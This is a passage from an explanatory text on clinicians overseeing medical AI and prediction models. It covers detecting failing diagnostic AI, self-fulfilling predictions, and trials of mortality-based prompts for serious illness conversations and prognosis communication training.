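Rejecting a wrong output protects one patient, but clinicians who use a model for months may also need to notice when its outputs in general have become less reliable. This can happen because the patients change, a data feed breaks or a laboratory switches to a different test. The Lahore trials, which used planted errors in a handful of cases, could not show whether physicians would notice such a decline.

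### A failing AI for heart sounds

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether 48 participants, whom they describe as physicians, would notice an AI becoming unreliable. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI suggesting one of the two labels for each. The researchers told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but had edited its answers so that it was correct on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also showed the sound wave of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

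Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The sounds had not become harder. Half the participants answered both before and after seeing the AI's answer, and the accuracy of their first answers did not fall. On average, participants would have done better to follow the AI every time in the first block and to ignore it in the other three.

The last block shows that catching a wrong output is different from noticing that a system is failing. The AI was wrong about every recording, and because there were only two possible answers, participants were correct whenever they rejected its advice. They did so nearly six times in ten. Yet only six of the 48 (12.5%) later mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 (37.5%) said so when the researchers asked about changes in the system. Average trust fell from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale,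 so participants were still neutral about the AI on average.

One likely reason is that a disagreement does not show who is mistaken, and participants got no feedback on whether they had been right. If a physician classifies 75% of recordings correctly and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's, the two will disagree on about 30% of recordings when the AI is 90% accurate, and on 50% when it is 50% accurate. A physician who notices the increase might blame the AI, a run of hard cases or their own tiredness.

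The participants seem to have blamed themselves. Those who judged first became less confident in their first answers, although these were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to question their own judgement instead of the AI's. What people hear about a system beforehand can affect their decisions. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found in three experiments with a medical theme that warnings reduced a biased AI's influence.

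Eighteen of the 48 "physicians" were final-year medical students, and only 11 were experienced doctors. Adjusting for experience did not change the results, but with so few experienced doctors, this is weak evidence that experience makes no difference. Real models also rarely deteriorate sharply within 40 cases, and a slower decline would probably be harder to notice. A decline would probably also be harder to notice in a model that gives probabilities, because some patients with a predicted risk of 10% will fall ill even when the model is accurate.

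### When following the model hides its error

In practice, clinicians learn what happened to some of their patients, which might help them notice a bad model. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this idea in two experiments with 223 physicians recruited online. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time. A supposed AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as not very sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

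The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment the drug worked equally well in both groups, and in the second it did not work at all. The overall recovery rates in the table follow from the other figures.

| | Experiment 1, "high" | Experiment 1, "low" | Experiment 2, "high" | Experiment 2, "low" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Received the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Chance of recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
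| Chance of recovery without it | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Expected recovery overall | 65% | 48% | 70% | 70% |
| Physicians' rating of the drug (0 to 100) | 70 | 51 | 68 | 47 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The AI's labels in the first experiment were meaningless, and patients labeled "high" recovered more often only because physicians gave more of them the drug. A physician who only counted recoveries would have seen about 19 among the 30 "high" patients and 14 among the 30 "low" ones, and would have concluded that the AI was right. If the physician had treated every "high" patient and no "low" ones, the recovery rates would have been about 70% and 20%, and the labels would have seemed even more accurate.

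To discover the error, a physician has to compare treated "low" patients with treated patients in the other group. The more closely the physician follows the AI, the fewer "low" patients are treated. In this experiment there were about 17 on average, and the number who recovered could vary by chance from 8 to 15. Self-fulfilling predictions about patients like Hans arise in much the same way, except that the physicians in this experiment still treated enough "low" patients to have some chance of noticing the error.

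The second experiment needs a further explanation, because the "high" and "low" groups recovered equally often whether or not physicians treated them. To see that the drug was useless, physicians had to notice that patients recovered just as often without it. They left only six or seven "high" patients untreated, which gave them little evidence. But they left about 19 "low" patients untreated, and about 13 of those recovered. Despite this evidence, physicians rated the drug 47 out of 100 for the "low" group. Vinas and colleagues attribute this to an illusion of causality, in which people who often see recovery follow a treatment come to believe that the treatment works.

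Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that a physician who knows nothing about a disease may be sensible to follow an official-looking classification. This is a better defence of the physicians' decisions to treat than of their ratings of the drug, whose results they had just seen 60 times. The mistake may also have little to do with AI, since an earlier version of the experiment, with members of the public and labels not attributed to an AI, produced the same pattern. Choosing sceptics as supervisors would not obviously help either. In the first experiment, physicians who liked AI or thought this one reliable were not significantly more influenced by its labels than the others.

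### Judging before the model does

Cognitive forcing techniques make people reason through a problem before they settle on a quick answer. With AI, this usually means that clinicians record their own judgement before they see the model's. The aim is to prevent anchoring, the tendency to start from the first figure or diagnosis one sees and adjust it too little.

Some of the supporting evidence comes from members of the public. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge whether defendants were guilty, and found that wrong advice from an AI harmed their judgments more when they saw it before forming a view. The paper also describes a similar result from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), in which people had to pick out the ingredient of a meal with the most carbohydrate. Those who answered before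 seeing the AI's advice followed wrong advice less, but still followed it sometimes.

An AI's suggestion can anchor physicians too. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarizes dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues in which experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better than the public did. But according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, physicians also deferred more when the AI's suggestion came first, especially if a language model had written an explanation for it.

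The heart-sound study found no such benefit. In the last block, the 24 participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the 24 who saw the AI's answer first. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives this 12.5-point difference an uncertainty interval from about -2 to 27 points, so judging first may not have made things worse. But those who judged first had been more accurate before they saw the AI's answers, and then gave up some of their correct ones.

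Specialists who judge a case before seeing a model's advice can be too reluctant to change their minds. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who examined X-rays of dogs. Those who judged first rarely revised their answers, and they agreed with the AI less often than those who saw its advice from the start, whether it was right or wrong. Worryingly, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

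The dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* also tended to keep their own answers. They did so in 487 of the 569 cases (86%) where they were right and the AI was wrong, but they switched in only 139 of the 1,384 cases (10%) where the AI was right and they were wrong. The advice therefore corrected 139 answers and made 82 wrong, a small net gain given that it could have corrected 1,384.

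In the trial by Everett and colleagues, seeing a language model's diagnostic advice first made no significant difference to physicians' overall scores. But the published version, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), reports that the trial had 70 physicians and could reliably detect only differences of about ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (uncertainty interval 1.1 to 16).

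These findings conflict less than they seem to. If judging first makes people keep their own answers, it should help when the AI is less accurate than they are and hurt when it is more accurate. Everett and colleagues' AI scored well above their unassisted physicians, so physicians who kept their own answer often kept a worse one. The AI in the X-ray study also outperformed the radiologists. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, GPT-5 put the right diagnosis among its top three in 77% of cases, compared with 37% for unassisted clinicians. Clinicians in that trial rarely abandoned a correct answer after seeing the AI's, but with such an accurate model they had few occasions to do so.

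On this account, judging first should have been most useful in the last block of the heart-sound study, where the AI was always wrong. It probably failed because participants did not stick to their initial answers. They rated their own skill at listening to hearts as middling, whereas the radiologists and dermatologists were working in their own specialties. They also had nothing to check, since the AI's output was only "normal" or "abnormal". In Everett and colleagues' trial, a physician noticed that the AI had listed a fever for a patient whose recorded temperature was 99.6°F, which is below the usual cut-off. Clinicians cannot catch this kind of error when a model gives only a label or a probability.

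The order can also affect the AI. In a sample of 58 cases from the same trial, the AI listed all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it was given them first, and in 3% when it was not. The researchers had instructed it to disregard the physician's answers. A physician who took the AI's agreement as independent support would be misled, so it is better to record a first judgement where the AI cannot read it. A prediction model with fixed predictors cannot copy a diagnosis from the notes, but its predictions can still reflect a doctor's suspicion if the predictors include antibiotic orders, as seems to have happened with the first Epic sepsis model.

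Clinicians have other reasons to judge a case before seeing the AI's advice. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's dislike of diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician in the story formed an opinion before consulting it. Many thought this order protected against the AI's mistakes, but the heart-sound results suggest that is too hopeful. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) recommend that clinicians judge first or in parallel, and that an independent second clinician review any case where clinician and AI disagree. They also note that cognitive forcing failed to reduce diagnostic errors in an earlier trial of medical students. The best argument for judging first may be that it gives hospitals the records they need to test whether overrides help patients.

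### Twenty patients a year

Even a doctor who keeps perfect records will usually have too few patients to detect a decline in a model's accuracy. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of death within 30 days of an operation for a certain kind of patient, and a surgeon operates on 20 of them a year. If the model is right, about two will die. Then the hospital begins to receive patients who are sicker in ways the model does not measure. The true risk doubles to 20%, so about four die instead of two, while the model still predicts 10%.

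Four deaths would not prove much. With an accurate model, four or more would still occur in about 13% of years, by bad luck. If the surgeon waits for a fifth death before becoming suspicious, false alarms drop to about 4% of years, but the surgeon will detect the doubled risk in only 37% of years. Pooling the results of 30 such surgeons changes this:

| | One surgeon, one year | Thirty surgeons, three months |
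| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 20 | 150 |
| Expected deaths if the risk is 10% | 2 | 15 |
| Expected deaths if the risk is 20% | 4 | 30 |
| Deaths needed to raise suspicion | 5 | 23 |
| Chance of detecting the doubled risk | 37% | over 90% |

The pooled figures would give a false alarm less than 5% of the time. They reveal the problem sooner and far more reliably because chance has less effect on the results of larger groups. Two extra deaths among 20 patients could easily be luck, but fifteen among 150 almost certainly are not.

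The example is optimistic because it assumes the surgeon hears about every death, including those after discharge. It also assumes that risk has doubled, which is a large error. Smaller errors, and errors in predicting rarer outcomes, take more patients to detect. Amoei and colleagues calculate that if a serious harm occurs in about 1% of cases, a hospital needs to check about 1,000 cases to expect ten such harms, and they regard this as a minimum. The surgeon with 20 patients a year would expect to see one such harm every five years.

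*The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) also warns against relying on clinicians' watchfulness to keep AI safe. Clinicians can still notice faults that have visible effects, such as a risk score that stays low in a deteriorating patient because the laboratory results never reached the model. They should report the first such case they see rather than wait for a pattern.

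Pooling results, however, does not reveal an error that everyone's treatment decisions conceal. If 30 physicians each saw the 60 patients in the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, and all gave the drug to every "high" patient and no "low" ones, their 1,800 results would support the false labels more convincingly than any one physician's 60. A hospital could discover the mistake only if some "low" patients received the drug, ideally in a trial that assigned it at random.

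## Survival predictions meant to start conversations

Even an accurate survival prediction helps a patient only if someone acts on it. Most people with cancer die without a documented discussion of their goals and treatment preferences, perhaps partly because doctors overestimate how long their patients will live. Two large American trials, about 25 years apart, tried to use predicted survival to improve conversations about dying. SUPPORT gave physicians computed survival estimates and a nurse to help with communication, but nothing measurably improved. A trial at the University of Pennsylvania gave cancer clinicians a short list of patients and a reminder, and conversations with those patients became about four times as common.

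### Survival estimates and a nurse

The Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments (SUPPORT) enrolled 9,105 adults with life-threatening illnesses at five teaching hospitals, and 47% of them died within six months. *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, 1995) describes two phases of two years each.

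In the first phase, the researchers observed the care of 4,301 patients. Only 47% of physicians knew when their patients preferred to avoid cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Physicians wrote 46% of do-not-resuscitate orders within two days of the patient's death. According to relatives, half of the conscious patients who died in hospital were in moderate to severe pain at least half the time.

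*The SUPPORT Prognostic Model* (Knaus, Harrell and colleagues, 1995) describes a model that the researchers developed from the same 4,301 patients. It predicted survival from the patient's diagnosis, age, days in hospital before joining the study, any cancer, neurological function and 11 physiological measurements from the third day of the study. Its AUC for 180-day survival was 0.79 in the first phase and 0.78 among new patients in the second. Physicians' own estimates ranked patients just as well but were slightly less well calibrated. Combining the model with the physicians' estimates raised the AUC to 0.82.

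The second phase was a controlled trial with 4,804 patients. The researchers randomly assigned physicians, grouped by specialty, to give usual care or to receive the intervention. Physicians in the intervention group got the patient's estimated chance of surviving to each day of the next six months. They also got predictions of how CPR would turn out and how disabled the patient would be after two months. A specially trained nurse talked repeatedly with the patient, the family and the staff to ask about preferences, explain likely outcomes, and encourage pain control and planning.

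In the intervention group, 40% of patients discussed their CPR preferences with a physician, compared with 37% of the control group. None of the five main outcomes improved: do-not-resuscitate orders, physicians' knowledge of their patients' wishes, pain, use of hospital resources, and days spent in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before death. The most promising result was for physicians' knowledge, where the adjusted ratio was 1.22 (uncertainty interval 0.99 to 1.49), so a modest benefit is possible. The interval for days in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma was 0.87 to 1.07, so a large reduction is unlikely.

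### Why the estimates changed so little

Moskowitz and Nelson (1995), in *The Best Laid Plans*, asked whether the fault lay with the intervention, with stubborn physicians or with the assumptions behind the project. Lynn, DeVries and colleagues (2000), in *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention*, sorted the published explanations into 11 groups, including that physicians ignored the nurses, that the intervention was too polite and that it started too late in each patient's illness. They examined ten of the 11 and judged each inadequate to explain the failure. But several of these researchers had worked on SUPPORT, and an explanation that is inadequate alone may still account for part of the failure.

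One of the ten was that the hospitals had not delivered the intervention as planned. In *Description of the SUPPORT Intervention*, Murphy, Kreling and colleagues (2000) conclude that delivery was vigorous and complete. The forecasts reached the care team on time in 83% of cases. But patients' own preferences were unavailable for 56% of patients in the first week, and for the rest they reached the team on time in only 39% of cases, so the team had them on time for about one patient in six.

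A more convincing explanation is that the estimates gave little new information to physicians, who could already rank patients by risk as well as the model could. A CancerNetwork commentary adds that SUPPORT's physicians were quite accurate on average, while patients with cancer generally overestimated their survival. Patients who acknowledged even a 10% chance of dying within six months were much more likely to prefer comfort care to life-extending treatment. The important gap in knowledge was between physicians and patients, and giving physicians better estimates could not close it unless they talked with their patients.

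*Dying patients may not want to discuss treatment* reports that fewer than a quarter of 1,832 patients from the second phase had discussed CPR with their physicians, and that 58% of the others were not interested in doing so. According to *Half of dying patients refuse to talk about it* (1997), a quarter of the patients who did not want to discuss their preferences did not want life-sustaining treatment. A physician who respects such a patient's silence but treats it as consent to all treatment may give care the patient would have refused.

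A recent experiment also suggests that better estimates don't change decisions by themselves. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) showed 51 oncologists three written cases of advanced lung cancer, first without and then with a survival estimate from a hypothetical algorithm. The share of the oncologists' life expectancy estimates that were accurate, meaning within a third of a benchmark, rose from 55% to 76%, which is unsurprising because the algorithm's estimates came from the same benchmark. Accuracy improved when the algorithm gave a range in months, but not when it only rated the patient's prognosis as good or poor compared with the oncologist's other patients.

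After seeing the survival estimate, oncologists changed only 1.3% of their recommendations about advance care planning (discussing future care while the patient still can) and 0.7% of those about referral to palliative care, the specialty that treats symptoms and supports people with serious illness. The case with the worst prognosis left little room for improvement, since 98% had already recommended planning before they saw the estimate. But Parikh and colleagues note that oncologists recommend these steps less often in practice than they did in the survey. A reminder may help more than a survival estimate if clinicians already believe they should have the conversation.

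### Lists and text messages in Pennsylvania

Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, tested such a reminder with 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients at nine cancer clinics from June to November 2019. They used a stepped-wedge design, in which every clinic starts with usual care and switches to the intervention at a randomly assigned time. The researchers combined the two smallest clinics, leaving eight groups. All eight gave usual care for the first four weeks, and then two groups switched every four weeks.

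Every Thursday, an algorithm used health records to estimate the risk of death within 180 days for each patient with an appointment the following week. Each clinician then received an email showing how many serious illness conversations they had held in the past four weeks and how that number compared with their colleagues'. The email linked to a list of up to six patients with the highest predicted risk, leaving out anyone below 10%. On the morning of the appointment, a text message reminded the clinician to consider a conversation. Clinicians could opt out of the reminder for any patient, and the software sent no reminder if a conversation had taken place in the previous two months.

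The list described these patients as people "who may benefit from an SIC" (serious illness conversation). It identified each patient, gave the author and date of any earlier conversation, and included a box for opting out. It apparently didn't show the score, so clinicians had no percentage to quote.

Clinicians documented a conversation at 3.6% of appointments with high-risk patients before the switch and at 15.2% after it. The adjusted increase was 11.6 percentage points (uncertainty interval 8.2 to 15.5). Across all patients, the rate rose from 1.3% to 4.6%. It also rose by nearly two percentage points among patients the algorithm had not flagged, perhaps because clinicians had got used to thinking about prognosis.

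The trial cannot separate the effects of the emails, the list and the texts. But clinicians had already been receiving weekly emails comparing them with their colleagues, from about a year before the trial until their clinic switched. The rate during that period was 3.6%, so the list and the texts probably account for most of the increase. A prompt may also work without a mortality prediction. CAPC's *Intervention to Promote Communication About Goals of Care for Hospitalized Patients* describes a randomized trial in which a "jumpstart guide" for clinicians increased the number of documented discussions.

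Clinicians still recorded no conversation at about 85% of appointments with high-risk patients. Some may have had the conversation without using the template that the researchers counted. In *Tool Identifies Patients in Need of Serious Illness Conversations*, Ravi Parikh, one of the investigators, told Relias Media that a few enthusiastic physicians accounted for most of the increase. Others doubted the algorithm because it had flagged patients they did not consider high-risk.

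### What happened near death

*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) followed the trial to 40 weeks, by which time it covered 20,506 patients. All figures in the table are unadjusted.

| | Usual care | Intervention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation recorded, appointments with high-risk patients | 3.4% | 13.5% |
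| Conversation recorded, patients who died | 19.5% | 31.4% |
| Chemotherapy or immunotherapy in the last 14 days of life | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Intensive care in the last 30 days of life | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Died in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| Entered hospice care before death | 59.6% | 60.6% |
| Average time in hospice care | 24 days | 26 days |

Conversations remained more common throughout, but the only aspect of care near death that changed significantly was drug treatment in the last two weeks of life. Doctors generally see such treatment as a sign of poor care, because it can make patients ill when they have little time to benefit.

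The evidence for this change is weaker than it appears. The unadjusted drop of about three points could easily be due to chance. The result is statistically significant only after adjustment for clinic and time period, which a stepped-wedge trial needs because the usual-care patients come from earlier weeks and a different mix of clinics. But the adjusted odds ratio of 0.25 implies a fall from 10.4% to about 3%, far below the observed 7.5%. An effect that large would be surprising, since only about 12 more of every 100 patients who died had a documented conversation.

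This measure also covers only patients who died. If a gloomy prognosis led some people to give up treatment that would have prolonged their lives, the prediction would be self-fulfilling and the figures would look better.

The Pennsylvania trial and SUPPORT had similar results on the outcomes they shared. Neither reduced time in intensive care or its use before death. The Pennsylvania trial got clinicians to start conversations, but SUPPORT did not. It also reached people at outpatient appointments, when many had more time to plan, while SUPPORT's patients were already in hospital and seriously ill.

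### The Serious Illness Conversation Guide

All the Pennsylvania clinicians had trained in the Serious Illness Conversation Guide, from the health research centre Ariadne Labs, between five and 18 months before the trial. The researchers excluded four clinicians who had not. The standard template for the clinicians' notes also followed the Guide. The low rate of conversations under usual care shows that training and feedback were not enough to make them routine. The same text messages might not work with clinicians who had never learned how to hold these conversations.

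The Guide suggests wording for each of these steps:

1. The clinician explains that they would like to talk about what may lie ahead and asks the patient's permission.
2. The clinician asks what the patient understands about the illness and how much they want to know.
3. The clinician shares the prognosis in a form that suits the answer. It can concern time, given as a range, or what the patient is likely to be able to do, or simply the uncertainty. The suggested sentences pair a hope or a wish with a worry. The clinician then stops talking and responds to what the patient feels.
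4. The clinician asks about the patient's goals, fears and sources of strength, the abilities they cannot imagine living without, what they would go through for more time, and how much their family knows.
5. The clinician sums up what they have heard, recommends next steps that fit it and checks that the patient agrees.
6. The clinician records the conversation and tells the others who care for the patient.

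The order matters because patients can say how much they want to hear before the clinician discusses survival. In an earlier randomized trial that Manz and colleagues (2020) cite, giving clinicians the Guide reduced anxiety and depression among patients with cancer, but the trial did not show that patients' care matched their goals any better.

Two British hospital sites gave patients more warning. *‘It’s given us the opportunity’* describes how the clinician introduced the idea, handed over an information sheet and invited the patient to a conversation at the next outpatient appointment. The plan allowed 30 minutes, and patients could bring a relative or decline. In Pennsylvania, the clinician got the text message on the morning of the visit, so a patient might have come expecting only a scan result. A clinician who gets such a message at the start of a crowded clinic could use that visit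 to invite the patient to a later conversation.

### Opening the conversation without the score

Suppose a woman with lung cancer is on this week's list, with a predicted 36% risk of dying within six months, the median for high-risk patients during the intervention. Her clinician should first consider whether her place on the list makes sense, since the best estimates in SUPPORT combined the model with the physician's judgement. The clinician might know that a new drug has just started to work, or that she has stopped eating.

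The clinician could then begin, "I'd like to talk about what might be ahead, so that we can plan for the care you'd want. Would that be all right today?" If the patient agrees, the clinician could ask what she has understood so far. She might say that the treatment seems to be working and that she wants the general picture but no figures. The clinician could answer, "I hope it keeps working for a long time. I'm also worried that you could get sick quickly, and I want us to be ready for that." After a pause, the clinician might ask what would matter most to her if her health got worse. If what matters most is being well enough for her daughter's wedding in the spring, that may affect which treatment they choose and when she takes a break from it.

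None of this requires mentioning the score, which was used to bring her to the clinician's attention. Reciting it could also mislead her. By the end of the Pennsylvania follow-up, 35% of the high-risk patients had died, compared with 3.4% of the others. Nearly two-thirds of the high-risk patients were still alive, so telling them that the computer thought they were dying would have been misleading. A patient's absence from the high-risk list does not justify putting off the conversation either, because 622 of the 1,417 deaths occurred among patients whom the algorithm had not classed as high-risk.

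If she says no, the clinician can ask whether to raise it another time or whether she would like someone else to be there. If she asks why the subject has come up today, the clinician needs to mention the list to answer honestly, just as with a suicide-risk flag. If she asks for a number, the clinician needs a trustworthy estimate and separate training in how to explain it.

### When the statistic proves wrong

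Clinicians worry about what happens after they give a prognosis. Krishnamurthy, Besculides and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 oncologists, nurses, nurse practitioners and social workers in New York for *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)*. ALERT predicts whether a patient with advanced cancer will die within six months. The hospital had not yet introduced it, so the clinicians were describing what they expected to happen.

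One clinician wondered whether quoting a statistic would backfire if "someone doesn't even live as long as predicted". This clinician tends to tell patients that some people fall outside the statistics and that nobody can predict which ones.

That is sensible, but part of the problem is how people translate the output. ALERT estimates only the chance of death within a fixed period. "You have about six months" is a different claim, and it may be wrong. A family that plans around six months and loses the patient after six weeks may feel cheated of the time they thought they had. A patient who lives for two years may regret having stopped work or refused a treatment. A clinician who mentions both possibilities at the start is less likely to mislead the patient.

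Some patients still want a definite answer. A social worker said that many Chinese immigrant patients ask how long they have because they want to prepare the funeral properly and speak to their relatives first. No mortality model can tell them exactly, but a clinician can ask what they need the time for and, if the risk is high, advise them to start on the most important things now.

Other clinicians feared that the prediction itself would cause distress. One oncologist described patients who recognise their decline gradually and peacefully, and said, "I don't want to disturb the peace." Krishnamurthy and colleagues reply that studies have linked hearing a prognosis to more realistic expectations, without loss of hope or harm to the relationship with the physician. These findings are reassuring, but doctors may be more willing to give a prognosis to patients they expect to cope well. The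 findings also don't justify pressing the information on someone who has said they don't want it.

The clinicians wanted to know how accurate ALERT was and whether it would keep up with new treatments. One oncologist suggested telling patients that the prognosis reflects what is known now and may change. A model built from records of patients who never took a new drug could well be too pessimistic about someone who is taking it.

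Still, most of the clinicians saw a use for the tool. A social worker thought it could temper the optimism of oncologists who had grown close to their patients. A nurse practitioner recalled a vascular surgeon who wanted to amputate even though the patient was close to dying of cancer, and thought an alert might have prompted the surgeon to call the oncologist first. That would be a good use of a prediction, as long as the surgeon calls the oncologist before mentioning the prediction to the patient. Otherwise the patient could learn his prognosis from someone who barely knows him.

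### Whether patients are better off

A documented conversation is only a means to an end, and researchers in recent trials have begun to ask patients how they are doing. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, studied 562 people with advanced lung or digestive-tract cancers at 15 clinics in a Tennessee network. Their algorithm used national guidelines to score each patient's need for palliative care. It did not predict survival, so the trial is indirect evidence about mortality models.

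The researchers randomly assigned whole clinics. In the intervention clinics, the oncologist received a message saying that the patient would be offered palliative care unless the oncologist opted out and gave a reason. If the oncologist did not opt out within 48 hours, a nurse phoned the patient, explained palliative care from a script and offered a visit. Oncologists opted out for about one patient in ten, and 63% of the remaining patients accepted.

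Within 12 weeks, 44% of patients in the intervention clinics had seen a palliative care specialist, compared with 8% in the others. Among those who died, 6.5% received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 16.1% with usual care. Only 20 patients in total received drugs this late, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Survival was similar in the two groups, so there was no sign that the extra palliative care shortened lives.

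Patients did not report a better quality of life or feeling more heard and understood. Only 78 patients completed a questionnaire at 24 weeks, so both results are weak evidence of no benefit. But they are a reason not to assume that more appointments make patients feel better cared for.

The other recent evidence is mixed. *Exploring the application of Artificial Intelligence in palliative care*, a 2026 review, found three randomized trials in which AI tools did better than usual care. One had the same benefits as the Pennsylvania trial, one increased palliative care consultations and reduced readmissions, and one reduced pain. The review also found that studies of predictive models often reported good accuracy but rarely showed that the models had changed patients' care.

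*A novel referral system to optimize timing to specialized palliative care*, also from 2026, compared 190 patients with advanced cancer from before a hospital introduced a digital referral tool with 190 from afterwards. The tool combined the patient's reported symptoms with signs of prognosis and the complexity of the case. About a fifth of patients got a referral in each period, although referrals came earlier for breast and prostate cancer. The share of patients admitted to hospital fell from 27% to 16%. The tool may not have caused this fall, since the overall referral rate did not change and the study did not randomize patients.

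Another option is to prompt patients as well as clinicians. *Behavioral economic implementation strategies to improve serious illness communication* describes a trial with 166 clinicians and about 5,500 patients whom an algorithm has classified as at high risk of dying within six months. The trial compares prompting clinicians, patients, both or neither. Patients who have already thought about the questions may find them easier to answer, or may raise the subject first. The main outcome is how soon a clinician documents a conversation, so showing that patients benefit would require additional measures, such as the Tennessee researchers' questions about feeling heard.

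## Training clinicians to explain predicted treatment outcomes

The Dutch SOURCE programme paired a prediction tool for cancers of the oesophagus (the gullet) and stomach with a course that taught clinicians to explain its output to patients who want to know their chances. In *Effect of a prediction tool and communication skills training on communication*, van de Water, Kuijper and colleagues (2023) compared how 31 clinicians explained treatment outcomes before and after they received both. Afterwards the clinicians were more precise and tailored the information better to the patient, although the patients in the study were played by actors.

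### Twenty consultations about one patient

Before the training, what a patient heard depended heavily on which clinician he saw. *Decision Making about Localized Esophageal Cancer Treatment* (Van de Water, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) analysed 20 of the trial's early recordings. In each, an actor played nearly the same patient, a 76-year-old man with operable oesophageal cancer. The standard treatment is chemotherapy and radiotherapy followed by surgery. At most half of patients survive five years with it, and the operation can cause serious complications and lasting trouble with eating and reflux. Patients can avoid the operation by having a higher dose of chemoradiotherapy, but only about 15% of those who do survive five years.

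All 20 clinicians described the standard treatment first. Fifteen mentioned chemoradiotherapy without surgery, ten mentioned treating only the symptoms, and one offered only the standard treatment. Each clinician named between zero and 11 side effects and complications. Only three listed the options before discussing the first one in detail.

Some of this variation is harmless, because a real patient would usually see several specialists before deciding. But a survival estimate for one treatment doesn't help patients choose if they don't know there is another, or hear about it only briefly near the end of the consultation.

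### The tool and the course

The tool is a website that clinician and patient look at together. *From Data to Insight* (Kuijper, 2025) describes its four prediction models, which cover curable and incurable cancer of the oesophagus and of the stomach. The clinician enters the patient's details and gets the chances of survival with each available treatment. The risks of surgical complications are partly personalized too. Most figures for side effects come from pooled studies, and those for quality of life come from a national survey of patients, so these figures are much the same for everyone.

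Doctors could benefit from help estimating how long patients will live. Kuijper describes a Dutch radiotherapy study that enrolled only patients whose doctors expected them to live at least three months, but a large proportion died sooner.

*Informing Patients With Esophagogastric Cancer About Treatment Outcomes* (2021) describes how developers asked patients, oncologists and other experts to comment on early versions of a tool for explaining these outcomes to patients. The final version has pictographs, bar charts and line graphs, and the clinician chooses which to show and how much detail to include.

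The course took about nine weeks. It began with e-learning, which, according to Veeva's *evidence based information provision to improve decision making after oesophagogastric cancer*, combined a video on using the tool with theory and tips on explaining risk. Two group sessions followed, in which clinicians practised and got personal feedback, and then an individual online feedback session. The course had four learning goals:

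1. Clinicians know the main dos and don'ts of explaining treatment outcomes.
2. They feel positive about using numbers and about their own ability to inform patients well.
3. They can use the tool in their own practice.
4. They can fit the information to what the patient wants to know and is able to understand.

### What changed after the training

Van de Water and colleagues invited 56 clinicians, and 31 from 11 centres completed the trial. Each held one simulated consultation before the training and another some months after it started. Medical oncologists saw a patient with stomach cancer that had spread, while surgeons and radiation oncologists saw one with curable oesophageal cancer. Two assessors rated how precisely the clinician described each outcome, without knowing which recordings were made after the training. "I don't know" scored 1 and a figure such as "50% of people" scored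 4. The researchers converted each clinician's average to a scale from 0 to 100.

The median gain was 6.93 points. One step on the original scale equals about 33 points on the new one, so the gain is roughly equivalent to a clinician moving up one step on one outcome in five. About a quarter of the clinicians became less precise.

The assessors also counted three kinds of remark. The table gives the median number per consultation.

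| | Curable cancer, before | Curable cancer, after | Advanced cancer, before | Advanced cancer, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relating outcomes to this patient's tumour, age or health | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Fitting the information to what the patient wants | 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Checking what the patient knows or understands | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |

The gains in the first two rows are statistically significant. Those in the third are in the same direction but not significant, and a trial of 31 clinicians could easily miss a modest improvement. The median consultation lasted 30 minutes before the training and 37.5 minutes after it. This difference was not significant either, but the trial could also have missed a real increase. Van de Water and colleagues hope the lack of a significant increase will make the programme easier to adopt, but a clinic with half-hour appointments should plan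 for the extra minutes.

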